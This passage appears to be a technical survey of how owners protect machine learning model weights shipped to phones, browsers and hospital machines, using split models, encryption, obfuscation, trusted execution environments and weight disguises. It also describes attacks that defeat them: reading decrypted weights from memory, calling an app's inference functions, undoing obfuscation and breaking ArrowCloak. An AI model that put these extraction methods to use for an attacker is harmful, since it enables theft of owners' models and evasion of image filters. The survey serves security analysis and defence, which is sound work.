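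A stronger method prevents the client from seeing any complete intermediate result. In *OptiPrime* (2026), the server subtracts a random number from the result while it is still encrypted. If the result is 13 and numbers wrap around at 100, the server might subtract 40, so that the client decrypts 73 and the server keeps 40. Neither number alone reveals the 13, and the two sides compute the next step jointly from their shares. If both follow the protocol, the client learns no more about the weights than it would from a cloud service. The drawbacks are the heavy computation on encrypted numbers and the repeated exchange of shares.

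Withholding parts of the model is unnecessary if the only goal is to protect the user. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the client decrypts intermediate values, computes the non-linear steps exactly and encrypts the results again. The model's weights are already public, so the decrypted values reveal nothing secret about it. An owner with secret weights would need to add protection for them before using this design.

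Pereteanu, Alansary and Passerat-Palmbach (*Split HE*, 2022) reduced the amount of encrypted computation by giving the client the middle layers of an image classifier. The server runs the first layer on an encrypted image, the client decrypts the result and runs the middle layers, and the server runs the last few layers, again on encrypted data. They tested this on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with an attacker who had 5,000 of the training images.

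| Final layers withheld | Time per image | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 s | 59.4% |
| 2 | 4.8 s | 57.6% |
| 3 | 11.3 s | 53.0% |
| 4 | 28.6 s | 42.2% |

The fourth layer gave the largest improvement but more than doubled the time. The fidelity in the first row is probably too low, because the attacker trained a replacement for the last layer instead of solving for its weights. The results also don't include a copy made without the shipped layers. Someone with 5,000 labelled images could train an ordinary classifier from scratch, so it is unclear how much the shipped layers helped the attacker.

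### Testing a cut on product C

A split protects a model if the exposed part doesn't help an attacker make a better copy than they could with queries alone. Jain and colleagues define a split as safe if, for every efficient attacker who has the exposed part and can query the model, there is an efficient attacker with queries alone whose copy has about the same expected loss. "Efficient" means that the attack's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The definition would therefore allow the second attacker to need a million times as many queries, a difference that matters greatly to an owner. A practical test should give both attackers the same number of queries and the same public models.

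The cuts also differ in what they reveal about the user if the withheld part runs on the owner's server.

| Withheld part | User's data the server can read | Exchanges per token |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | hidden states and the likely next words | one |
| Bottom decoder layers | the text itself | one |
| Largest components | the text and many hidden states | up to one per split table |
| Layers run on encrypted hidden states | only the amount of text | at least one per withheld layer |

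These methods work offline only if the withheld part runs inside a TEE on the customer's machine, which product C needs anyway. Encrypted hidden states might satisfy the hospital's privacy rules, but they would still have to leave the building for every token.

SOLID would withhold product C's first decoder layer, which takes up only about 440 MB, but this may protect little because the owner fine-tuned a public model. An attacker can replace the withheld layer with the public model's first layer instead of random weights, and the published tests don't cover this attack. The owner can test it with little effort by making the same substitution and measuring the loss. If the loss hardly rises, withholding the layer protects almost nothing.

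SLIP has a similar problem, because a table's largest components may come almost entirely from the public model. But Jain and colleagues allow any split in which the two parts add up to the original table, so Product C's owner could ship the public weights unchanged and withhold only the difference that fine-tuning made. The exposed part would then pass the test automatically, since every attacker already has those weights.

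This works best if the owner chooses the split before fine-tuning and limits the difference to a few components per table. With 16 components, the withheld part of a 4,096 by 4,096 table is 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the table. The TEE would still have to mask the hidden states with fresh noise, or the hospital's administrator could solve for the difference. Each changed table requires more masking, so the owner has a reason to fine-tune as few tables as the medical task allows.

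## Shipping encrypted weights to the client

Shipping the whole model in encrypted form is simpler than splitting it, which requires the owner to choose and test a cut and keep two programs working together for every token or photograph. Product B's owner could put the encrypted 10 MB face check in the banking app and send each phone a key. Unpacking the app would then not be enough to read the weights. But the phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker who owns the phone may be able to copy them.

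### From the owner's server to a running model

The owner first encrypts the weights file with authenticated encryption, usually AES-GCM, which hides the contents and makes changes detectable. AES-GCM turns a secret key and a second number, called a nonce, into a long stream of random-looking bits. It flips each bit of the file where the stream has a 1, so applying the same stream again restores the file. It also computes a short tag from the key, the nonce and the encrypted file, and the device checks this tag before using the weights.

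The tag lets the device reject a file that has been altered. Without it, an attacker could change weights they can't read. Computers store the sign of a weight in a single bit, and flipping that bit in the encrypted file also flips it in the decrypted one. In the toy network, changing the cat row from (1, 1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0) lowers the cat logit from 3 to 1, and the network outputs "dog".

Each version of a model needs a different combination of key and nonce. If two versions share the same combination, both are encrypted with the same keystream, and anyone who has both encrypted files can XOR them to see which bits changed. Someone who also has the old version unencrypted can recover all of the new one.

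The key has to be sent separately from the encrypted file. Nayan and colleagues note that some developers have packed the key or licence into the same app as the model, where an attacker can get both. It is safer for the app to request the key from the owner's server, which first checks that the user has a valid account and that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app. Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest can support the second check. The server can also count devices and stop issuing keys for an old version, but it cannot disable a copy that someone has already made.

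Companies that license models to app developers often add a licence check to the encryption. Sun and colleagues describe offline licences, which work on any number of devices without a connection, and online licences, which require each device to contact the vendor first. One vendor charged $10,000 for up to 10,000 online authorisations. In some apps, the software checked the licence before decrypting the model, but the developer had left the licence file unprotected, so a thief could copy the licence instead of breaking the encryption.

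Once the key arrives, the app places it in the device's key store, a part of the operating system that uses keys on an app's behalf without revealing them. The server can encrypt the model's key so that only that device's key store can decrypt it, which makes a copy useless on any other device. But the key store carries out the app's requests, so someone who controls the app can make any request the app could.

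When the user opens the face check, the app decrypts the weights into memory and passes them to the runtime, the software library that runs the model. The app should never write the decrypted weights to storage, where they would remain after it closes.

Decryption is fast. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues encrypted a 1 MB file in 0.05 seconds and decrypted it in 0.02. The time grows in proportion to file size, so product B's model would take 0.2 seconds to decrypt. Their largest file, of 1,340 MB, took less than 10 seconds on the phone and less than 3 on a desktop computer. Product C's 16 GB would therefore take at most about 36 seconds on a similar desktop each time the hospital started the model.

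| Step | What it stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the file and add a tag | reading weights from the app package or a download, and altering them unnoticed | getting the key |
| Send the key after checking the account and app | using a copied file without an account, and collecting models from thousands of apps at once | signing up as a customer |
| Keep the key in the key store | moving the key to another device | controlling the app that uses the key |
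| Decrypt only into memory | finding readable weights in storage | reading the memory while the model is loaded |
| Run the model | nothing | reading the memory, and querying the model |

### What Apple, Android and browsers provide

Apple does most of this work for developers. Xcode, its programming tool, encrypts a model in the company's Core ML format and uploads the key to Apple's server. Pastuszak (2026) reverse-engineered the process in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. The encryption is AES with a 128-bit key. The phone downloads this key when the app first launches, so the first use needs a connection. The phone's request identifies the key, the model and the developer's team. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the download and decryption in heavily obfuscated code, and Pastuszak could not extract the key.

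Android includes a key store, often backed by separate hardware, but developers have to encrypt the model and run the server that issues keys themselves. Key stores are slow with large files, so an app typically uses the key store to decrypt only the model's key, then decrypts the weights with ordinary code. The model's key therefore passes through the app's memory, where an attacker may find it.

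Samsung's Knox security system can encrypt models in several formats, and free packages are available for particular machine learning frameworks. Nayan and colleagues suspect that so many models are unprotected partly because most such tools work with only one vendor's products or one framework. Obfuscating the app's code is no substitute for encrypting the model. xckevin points out in *End-to-End Android On-Device AI Model Security* that ProGuard, a common obfuscation tool, doesn't alter the model file.

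A web page can imitate the same steps. Its script downloads the encrypted file, gets a key after the visitor signs in, and calls the browser's built-in cryptography to decrypt the file. The browser can mark the key as non-extractable, so that the script can use it but not read it. However, the browser returns the decrypted weights to the script as ordinary data, so a visitor can pause the script with the developer tools and save the weights.

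| | Apple Core ML | Android app | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who encrypts the model | Xcode | the developer, or a vendor's tool | the developer |
| Who issues the key | Apple | usually the developer | the developer |
| What guards the key | FairPlay | the Android key store | the browser's cryptography |
| Who can reach the decrypted weights | someone who defeats FairPlay or reads the memory it protects | someone who controls the phone's operating system or the app | any visitor with developer tools |

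For product A, such a scheme would stop programs that collect model files from thousands of websites, and the key server would record who requested a key. It would not meet the owner's stated requirement that no visitor be able to obtain a complete copy of the model.

### The readable copy in memory

Ordinary runtimes accept only unencrypted weights. An app can erase its decrypted copy after loading the model, but the runtime keeps another copy, often rearranged for speed, for as long as the model is in use. A graphics processor may hold a copy too.

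People can often take control of the operating system on their own phone, which can read every app's memory. Product C's administrator has that control from the start. Most runtimes are also open source. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that an attacker can therefore find the function that loads models and record what the app passes to it. The app has already decrypted the model by then, so a longer key or a second layer of encryption makes no difference.

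Decrypting one layer at a time would reduce how much of the model is readable at any moment. But every inference uses every layer, so an attacker who recorded them one after another would soon have them all. This method would also be very slow for product C, which would have to decrypt 16 GB for every token.

Encryption works much better against people who do not control the device. A malicious app on a bank customer's phone normally cannot read the banking app's memory, and someone who steals a backup disk from the hospital gets only an encrypted file.

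### Why browsers have no protected path

Browsers can play an encrypted video without exposing the decrypted frames to the web page's script, because a separate module decrypts the video and passes the frames towards the screen. To protect a model in the same way, the browser would have to pass the decrypted weights to the processor that runs the model without letting the script or the user read them on the way.

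In July 2022 the developers of the Web Machine Learning Model Loader API asked the W3C's technical architecture group to review their proposal. A page would give the browser a complete model file, and the browser would load and run it. The proposal also raised the possibility of a "DRM-like solution" (digital rights management, or copy protection) to protect models.

The reviewers disliked the idea. One objected that DRM had already put black boxes into the web's security model, and wanted to see a serious need and broad support before anyone did the same for machine learning models. Another thought it would be hard to run a user's data through a model locally without access to the model. The group asked the developers to leave model protection for future work and to involve the reviewers if they ever pursued it seriously. The developers, one of whom expected it to take "a crazy huge amount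 of work", agreed and decided to concentrate on open formats.

Others thought the comparison with films went too far. A reviewer posting as cynthia, who also opposed DRM, pointed out that video protection makes people run secret code, while a model file mostly contains numbers for known operations such as multiplication. Protecting it would be closer to secure delivery from a website to the processor, though it might still prevent outsiders from studying how the model reached its answers. Another participant, yuhonglin, agreed with Mayes that companies needed protection before they would put their best models on the web, and thought the proposed interface was the most likely place for it because the browser would load the model itself. By contrast, pages that run models through WebAssembly or the browser's graphics interfaces handle the weights in their own code.

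At a meeting in October, one reviewer called the discussion moot, saying no hardware could support such a scheme. The group wanted to avoid endorsing DRM, but it did not mention DRM in its closing comment. It accepted the proposal with a reservation about an unrelated programming detail.

The review therefore postponed protection for models without prohibiting it. Browsers still don't offer any. WebNN, the W3C's interface for running neural networks on a device's own hardware, takes its weights from ordinary arrays that the page's script fills. According to Chromium's security guidelines, hiding weights from the user is infeasible.

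### How often have researchers recovered encrypted models?

In the first large survey of protected models in apps, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models. The researchers identified encrypted files by their randomness, after ruling out compressed ones. Protection was much more common in China, where 66% of the machine learning apps in the largest store sample had it, compared with 26% on Google Play.

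The researchers then ran some of the apps with encrypted models on their own phones and searched the memory with a deliberately simple tool. They analysed 82 apps, got the machine learning feature to run in 29, and recovered models from 18, which is 62% of the 29 or 22% of the 82. Their abstract overstates this as 66% of the apps that used protection. Even the 62% covers only the 29 apps in which the feature ran. Many of the other apps required a local bank account or a phone number that the researchers could not get, so those failures are not evidence of how well the encryption works. The sample was not fully random, because they chose the Chinese apps for popularity and variety.

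In the successful attacks, encryption did little to protect the models once an app was running. The paper describes 15 of the apps in detail, and in 12 of them the decrypted model was still in memory when the app was about to free that memory. One loan app had encrypted each model, bundled them and encrypted the bundle again. It had to decrypt both layers before it could use the models, and the researchers found them decrypted in its memory. Because many apps share models, 347 apps used the models and protection that the researchers had defeated in 18.

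A later study by Nayan and colleagues examined about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them unique, and could extract 34% of the unique models directly from the packages. The share was 49% when they counted every copy, so unprotected models tended to appear in more apps. The share of models they could extract rose over the period, even though more protection tools had become available.

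By contrast, their attempt on encrypted models did not recover a single complete, usable model. They used the same memory-searching tool as Sun and colleagues, which handles only two file formats. Just 27 of the different models were both encrypted and in one of those formats, and the researchers tested ten of these, picked at random.

The reported failures were mostly due to access problems. Some apps blocked the tool, some never ran the model, and others required a foreign phone number or a local bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. These obstacles may not stop a motivated attacker, since a fraudster who attacks product B may well have an account at the bank, and a rival could pay someone to adapt the tool to one particular app.

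Ten failures are also too few to show that protection had improved. If the tool had succeeded as often as it did for Sun and colleagues, 18 times in 82, it would still have had about a one-in-twelve chance of failing all ten times. Nayan and colleagues' result is better evidence that stealing encrypted models in bulk is laborious, because an attacker has to set up each app, find a way to trigger the model, and understand its format. That labor helps protect a model that is one of thousands a thief might take, but it offers little protection to a model valuable enough to attack on its own.

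### Using a model without decrypting it

A thief can also use the model through the app, without breaking the encryption. DeMistify, a tool built by Ren and colleagues, does this. It finds the functions through which an app's ordinary code calls its machine learning library, works out their order, and calls them with the attacker's inputs. The app then checks its licence, decrypts the model and returns an answer. Of the apps they tested, 821 stored models in custom formats, which can make a copied file very hard to interpret. The tool could still use the models in 88% of those apps.

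Pastuszak did much the same on an iPhone. After failing to decrypt the Core ML model, Pastuszak attached a debugger to the running app, called its prediction function directly and controlled the inputs. This gives an attacker the model's outputs but not its weights, and only while the app is running. It would suit product B's fraudster, who could repeatedly test altered photographs without the bank seeing the queries, but it would be a clumsy way to build a rival product.

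Recent public cases involve unencrypted models or files other than weights. In 2025, Guyomard and colleagues at the security company Skyld AI reverse-engineered SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that detects nudity in images so that the Messages app can blur them. Google had shipped the model unencrypted, and the researchers recognized it by a standard marker near the start of the file. The model stored its weights as 8-bit integers to save space. To recover an approximate weight, they subtracted a fixed number, the zero point, from the stored integer and multiplied the result by a scale. With a zero point of 10 and a scale of 0.02, for example, a stored 35 stands for 0.5. The rebuilt model behaved almost exactly like the original, and they used it to find small changes to images that made the filter misjudge them.

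The other case did involve decryption. In *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, BlueFalconHD published decrypted files from Apple's AI features and a way to retrieve the key. These were safety files for the models, not the models' weights, and the case is not evidence that anyone has broken the Core ML scheme that Pastuszak studied.

### Making the copy hard to read

An owner who expects someone to reach the weights in memory can try to make them hard to understand. Obfuscation changes the form of a model or program so that it works as before but is difficult to read or reuse. ModelObfuscator, a tool for Google's TensorFlow Lite format, gives the model's operations random names, hides their weights and adds layers that don't affect the output. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, it slows models by only about 1%, but increases their memory use by about 20%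 and adds between 3.2 and 59.8 MB to the app. Even 3.2 MB would be about a third of the size of product B's model.

*DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who watches the model run can easily undo renamed operations and added layers. A renamed operation still needs the correct weights to run, and an added layer is easy to spot because skipping it doesn't change the output. The attack recovered 98.76% of the weights across ten models, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model.

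Their own defence keeps the weights disguised even while the model runs by multiplying one layer's weights by a random factor and dividing a later layer's weights by the same factor. In the earlier toy network, doubling one row of the first layer and halving the matching numbers in the last layer likewise left every logit unchanged.

Many mobile models use a version of ReLU that also caps values at 6, which complicates the trick. Doubling 4 gives 8, which the cap would reduce to 6, and halving that later gives 3 instead of 4. DynaMO therefore uses factors below 1 and adds a layer that restores the original scale and applies the cap again. With a factor of 0.5, 10 becomes 5, passes under the first cap, returns to 10 and is reduced to 6 by the second cap, matching the original model's output.

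Against DynaMO, the same attack recovered only 52.52% of the weights. On a phone, DynaMO increased the average time for 1,000 inputs from 73.9 to 74.8 seconds and average memory use from 58.4 MB to 74.8 MB.

The drop to 52.52% makes the protection look much stronger than it is. Zhou and colleagues counted a weight as recovered only if it was within 0.0001 of the owner's original. Rescaled weights fail that test, even though the rescaled model gives practically the same answers. A thief who copies all the rescaled weights and the code that runs them has a working copy. The disguise mainly hinders a thief who wants to rebuild the model in a standard format, because the attack correctly identified only 57.60% of the operations.

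*Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) proposes getting rid of the model file. Its tool, CustomDLCoder, picks out the parts of the TensorFlow Lite library that a model needs and generates a C++ program that does the same computation. The programs for 11 test models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals and ran faster because they left out the general-purpose code. On a phone, the average time per input fell from 117.4 to 88.9 milliseconds.

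None of the attacks in the paper worked on these programs, but all of them relied on finding or converting a model file. A keyword search found all 11 models after ModelObfuscator disguised them, but none after CustomDLCoder turned them into code. The tests did not include recording the weights from memory while the program ran. Huang, Zheng and colleagues also describe a tool called REDLC, which takes programs made by another model compiler, works out the original network and rebuilds it in a form that an attacker can train further.

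A more basic limit is that obfuscation cannot make a complete copy of the model useless. If *f* is the original model and *g* the obfuscated one, customers need *g*(*x*) to equal *f*(*x*), apart from rounding, for every input *x*. Anyone who copies all of *g* and can run it can therefore get the same results as *f* without understanding any of the weights. Obfuscation can still make a stolen model harder to improve or combine with another, and it can slow down product B's fraudster, who wants to calculate exactly how each pixel affects the result.

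### Tying a model to its app

Making a model file give wrong answers outside its own app can stop a thief who takes only the file. *MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang, 2021) does this by subtracting secret numbers from the weights of one or more layers. Suppose the secret numbers for the toy network's first row of weights, (1, −1), are 7 and 4. The file then contains (−6, −5). When the genuine app runs the model, it regenerates 7 and 4 from a short secret signature and adds them back. For the measurements (2, 1), the genuine app gets the correct result, 1, but another app running the stolen file gets −17, which ReLU turns into zero.

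The signature is much smaller than the model, so it is easier to guard. The app also computes a fingerprint of the model file before loading it and stops if the file has changed.

On five image classifiers, these steps added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time, an increase of 50 to 69%. Once a model was running, each inference took at most 16 milliseconds (3%) longer. The tool protected 37 of 58 real apps automatically (Huang, Zheng and colleagues give the total as 43). It failed on the others because they used unsupported file formats or operations, or lacked the type of image-processing layer the tool modifies. Product C's language model has no such layers, so its owner would need a different version of the tool.

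A thief who runs the genuine app can still defeat the scheme. After the app adds the secret numbers to (−6, −5), the original row (1, −1) is in memory, where the thief can copy it. Hua and colleagues suggest keeping the signature on a server or in the phone's protected memory, but this does not hide the restored weights. To hide those too, the phone would have to use memory its owner cannot read for both the addition and the multiplication that follows.

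## Running the shipped model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides memory that the phone's owner cannot read. The processor blocks access from the operating system, and so from anyone who has taken over the system, so the weights can stay protected while the model runs.

### How the weights get in

Most phones have a TEE called TrustZone in their Arm processors. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) describes how TrustZone creates two separate environments on the same processor core. Android runs in one, and a much smaller operating system runs in the other. The smaller system has its own part of the memory, which the hardware stops Android from reading.

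Before releasing the key, the owner's server uses attestation to check that the request comes from a genuine TEE running the right program, since an attacker could imitate a TEE on an ordinary computer. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The TEE produces a signed report on the code it is running, and the server checks the report. The device then downloads the encrypted weights, and the TEE obtains a key over a channel that only it and the server can read. The TEE decrypts the weights in its own memory, so the phone's ordinary software handles only the encrypted file.

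After that, the app sends inputs and receives answers, and someone who searches the phone's ordinary memory won't find the weights. An attacker can still query the model through the app, so a TEE doesn't stop them from using its answers to imitate it. Attestation also shows only which program is running, so it will still succeed if the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights.

These environments are small and slow. In 2019, programs in OP-TEE, a common TrustZone operating system, could use only about 7 MB of protected memory. Even product B's 10 MB model would not have fit, though the app could have decrypted and run it one layer at a time. According to Zhang and colleagues, running a whole model in a TEE can make it about 50 times slower, mostly because the TEE cannot use the graphics processor. Engineers have tried to avoid this slowdown by bringing a faster chip into the TEE,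 by leaving part of the model outside, and by disguising the weights before sending them to an ordinary graphics processor.

### Fitting the whole model inside

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran complete language models in TrustZone. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 GB of memory at one byte per weight, and phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps. Allocating the memory only when the user asks a question caused a delay of 11.6 seconds on the test board. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing a continuous block of memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Most of the rest was spent reading the weights from storage. The main processor then took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

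The system hides most of the loading time by starting to compute before all the weights are loaded. A model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the TEE can run the first layer while it decrypts the second and allocates memory for the third. It can also keep the first few layers in memory between requests.

To speed up the computation, the TEE uses the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for this kind of work. The NPU's control software has about 60,000 lines of code, and if all of it ran inside the TEE, a flaw in any line could expose the weights. Wang and colleagues put only the part that starts a job and collects the result, about 1,000 lines, inside the TEE. The ordinary operating system still schedules the jobs, and the TEE takes control of the NPU and checks each job before running it.

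Compared with the same models running unprotected, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and test, and later tokens came 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. The comparison was strict because the unprotected version also used the faster loading method. The factor of 50 therefore comes mainly from running without an accelerator, and a TEE that can use one slows the model far less.

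Installing such a system requires changes to both of the device's operating systems, which the manufacturer controls on a retail phone. Wang and colleagues added only 112 lines to the TEE's operating system and 364 to Linux, but they worked on a development board that they fully controlled.

### Leaving part of the model outside

If the accelerator cannot be part of the TEE, the owner can protect some layers inside the TEE and run the rest on the graphics processor. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) protects layers near the output this way, so its design is a split model with both parts on one device.

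Zhang and colleagues attacked this design and four others. The attacker took a public model with the same architecture, replaced its weights with any that the device exposed, and trained the result on answers from the protected model. The table shows the average accuracy of the copies and of the query-only baseline across three image networks and four datasets.

| What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy relative to the baseline |
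|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 |
| ReLU layers, with the other layers disguised (ShadowNet) | 4.28 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 4.03 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76 |
| Slices trained separately (TEESlice) | 1.23 |
| Everything | 1.00 |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 3.76 to 3.92 for the earlier schemes, but that range excludes the two that did worst. ShadowNet was no better than no protection, because the attacker could recover 95% of its disguised weights using the public model.

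Protecting more layers helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how many are enough. When they protected layers of AlexNet, an older image network, starting from the output, they had to protect all of the computation on one dataset and 39% on another to match the baseline. An owner would have to repeat the attacks for every model.

They traced the problem to when the model is divided. The earlier schemes train a model on private data before dividing it, so the private data influences every layer. TEESlice, their own design, divides the model first. It leaves a public network unchanged outside the TEE and trains small additional pieces, called slices, on the private data. Only the slices need protection, and the training removes as many of them as it can without losing accuracy. This is similar to shipping public weights openly and withholding the changes made by fine-tuning.

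TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the computation inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) that the other schemes would have needed for the same security. Zhang and colleagues say it protects a model as well as running the whole model in the TEE, which slightly overstates their results. For one network, an attacker's copy of the model protected by TEESlice classified 31% of test images correctly, compared with 15% for a copy made when the whole model ran in the TEE. The original classified 93% correctly, so the attacker's copy was still far from useful.

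The exposed layers can also reveal something about the training data, which product C's owner wants to protect. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular image had been in the training set. For a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, the attacker was right 70% of the time with every layer exposed and 65% with only the last layer protected. With TEESlice, the figure was 50%, the same as guessing.

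TEESlice changes how the owner builds the model, so it cannot protect one that already exists. *TensorShield* (2025) instead protects the weight tensors that matter most to an attacker. The paper reports that its method runs 5.85 times as fast as earlier protected schemes on average, and up to 25 times as fast, while using 59% less energy. These comparisons are with other protected models, so they don't show how much slower the method is than running an unprotected one. The right cut varied so much in the tests by Zhang and colleagues that an owner should attack the selected cut on its own model before relying on it.

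### Disguising the weights

The third design gives the graphics processor every large table of weights, but in a changed form. The graphics processor does the multiplication, and the TEE corrects the result.

Suppose a layer's weight matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). For the hidden state (2, 1), the correct results are 7 and 4. The TEE doubles the first row, triples the second and swaps them, so the graphics processor receives (3, 6) and (6, 2). It multiplies these by (2, 1) and returns 12 and 14. The TEE swaps the results back to 14 and 12, then divides them by 2 and 3 to get 7 and 4.

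For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the graphics processor does about 16.8 million multiplications per token, while the TEE does 4,096 divisions. The TEE must also mask the hidden states, as in SLIP.

Adding a random number to every weight would disguise the model much better, but to undo this, the TEE would have to multiply the hidden state by the complete table of random numbers, which is as much work as the original multiplication. A disguise saves work only if it has some simple structure, and an attacker can look for that structure. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes each used one or more of the same four steps: reordering rows, rescaling them, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a low-rank table. Six of the seven used only one.

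### ArrowMatch, ArrowCloak and the attack that broke it

In 2025 one team published ArrowMatch, an attack on such disguises, and ArrowCloak, a stronger disguise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes both and presents an attack that breaks ArrowCloak.

ArrowMatch works on models that their owners fine-tuned from public ones. Each row of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Its direction usually stays about the same, because fine-tuning turns it only slightly, rescaling changes its length, and reordering changes its place in the table. An attacker can therefore compare the direction of each disguised row with those of the public rows using cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

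Suppose the public rows in the example are (3.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1). The disguised row (3, 6) has a similarity of 0.68 with the first and 0.998 with the second, so it must correspond to the second. It is 2.94 times as long as that public row, close to the secret factor of 3. Dividing it by 2.94 gives about (1.02, 2.04), close to the true row of (1, 2). The other row comes out as (3.06, 1.02) instead of (3, 1). ArrowMatch then refines the lengths by training on answers from the protected model. In a real table, matches are even clearer because unrelated rows with hundreds of numbers are almost always nearly at right angles to each other.

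ArrowCloak hides the directions by adding a different multiple of one secret row, the mask, to each row. The mask is a secret mixture of the layer's rows. In the example, twice the original first row minus the original second gives the mask (5, 0). After doubling and tripling, the rows are (6, 2) and (3, 6). Subtracting the mask twice from the first gives (−4, 2), and adding it three times to the second gives (18, 6). The first disguised row resembles neither original, and the second points in exactly the direction of the original first row, so ArrowMatch would pair it with the wrong public row.

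Undoing this still takes little computation. For the hidden state (2, 1), the disguised rows give −6 and 42. The TEE multiplies the mask by the hidden state once, which gives 10. It adds 20 to the first result and subtracts 30 from the second to get 14 and 12, then divides by 2 and 3 as before.

The weakness is that every row contains the same mask. In the example, the mask changes only the first number in each row, so the second numbers, 2 and 6, are unchanged. In a real table the mask points in an unknown direction, but adding multiples of it to hundreds of rows makes the table vary far more in that direction than in any other. Liu and colleagues estimated that direction with the singular value decomposition, which SLIP also uses to split tables. On three models, their estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

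They then removed that direction from both the disguised and the public rows, which in most of BERT-base's tables leaves 767 of 768 dimensions for comparison. They matched disguised rows to public rows one to one. For each pair, they estimated how much the owner had stretched the row and how much mask it contained, and reversed both. Because they started from the disguised row, the result kept nearly all of the owner's fine-tuning.

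The attack put at least 99.92% of rows in the right place on all six models tested. The three rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5% of inputs. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base. It made no queries to the protected model, so the owner would have had nothing to detect.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as Learning with Errors, the problem of finding secret numbers in equations that contain small random errors. Much modern cryptography relies on this problem being hard. To support their claim, the designers needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like that problem, which does not prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break. The rewritten equation also lacked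 the randomness that Learning with Errors requires. Even when Liu and colleagues built a model whose fine-tuning changes did look like random errors, the attack still matched 99.9% of the rows.

An obvious fix is to use several masks. Liu and colleagues tested this on a BERT-base model that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

| Number of masks | Rows correctly matched | Copy agrees with original | TEE's correction work, compared with doing the multiplications itself |
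|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% is no better than guessing, so 512 masks defeat the attack. But with that many masks, the correction takes as much arithmetic as running the tables inside the TEE, so there is no reason to use the graphics processor.

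### Newer disguises

These schemes often change their secret factors and masks every few rounds so that an attacker cannot build up observations. Zhou and colleagues showed that these changes can instead help the attacker. The underlying weights stay the same, so an attacker can compare four differently disguised versions to separate the masks from the weights. After a final round of training on at most 1% of the original amount of data, their copies of ArrowCloak-protected models averaged 90.3% accuracy. Copies made from the exposed original averaged 91.1%, and copies made from the public model and the same data averaged 62.5%. The other disguises they tested gave similar results.

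Saini and colleagues instead filtered out reused masks and then recovered the secret orderings one layer at a time, starting at the input, where they could work out the first ordering from the shuffled token embeddings.

Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the rows together, and likewise the columns, so that no disguised row corresponds to a single original. This reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%. They tested it only with their existing attack, which relies on rows staying separate, and they do not claim that it would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

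Their timings also show that a disguise can slow a model a lot even when it needs little arithmetic. One block of BERT-base protected with ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, and the graphics processor was working for only 6 of them. Most of the rest was spent moving data in and out of the TEE and correcting results. The prototype used Python and ordinary network sockets, so a commercial version should be much faster, but each protected layer would still have to exchange data with the TEE.

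Amulet reduces these exchanges to two per request, however large the model is. The TEE disguises the whole model once and stores it in ordinary memory. For each request, it masks the input, lets the graphics processor run every layer, and unmasks the final answer. The disguise multiplies each table by random matrices on both sides, which mixes its rows and columns. Functions such as ReLU act on each number separately and would give wrong results on mixed numbers, so Mao and colleagues place these numbers in a larger matrix, shuffle it, and shrink it again after the calculation.

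On networks from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as without protection, but it was still eight to nine times as fast as running everything in the TEE. With that slowdown, a face check that normally takes 50 milliseconds would take 140 to 240 milliseconds, which a customer might not notice, while a language model that normally writes 20 tokens a second would write four to seven.

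Mao and colleagues claim an information-theoretic proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. Such a proof would hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power, unlike ArrowCloak's argument, which depended on a problem being hard to solve. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested their attacks on Amulet. However, a thief may not need the original weights. The disguised model in ordinary memory computes every layer, so anyone who learned to mask inputs and unmask answers as the TEE does would have a working copy. The device's owner can choose the inputs and watch what the TEE turns them into, so those two steps are the obvious place to attack.

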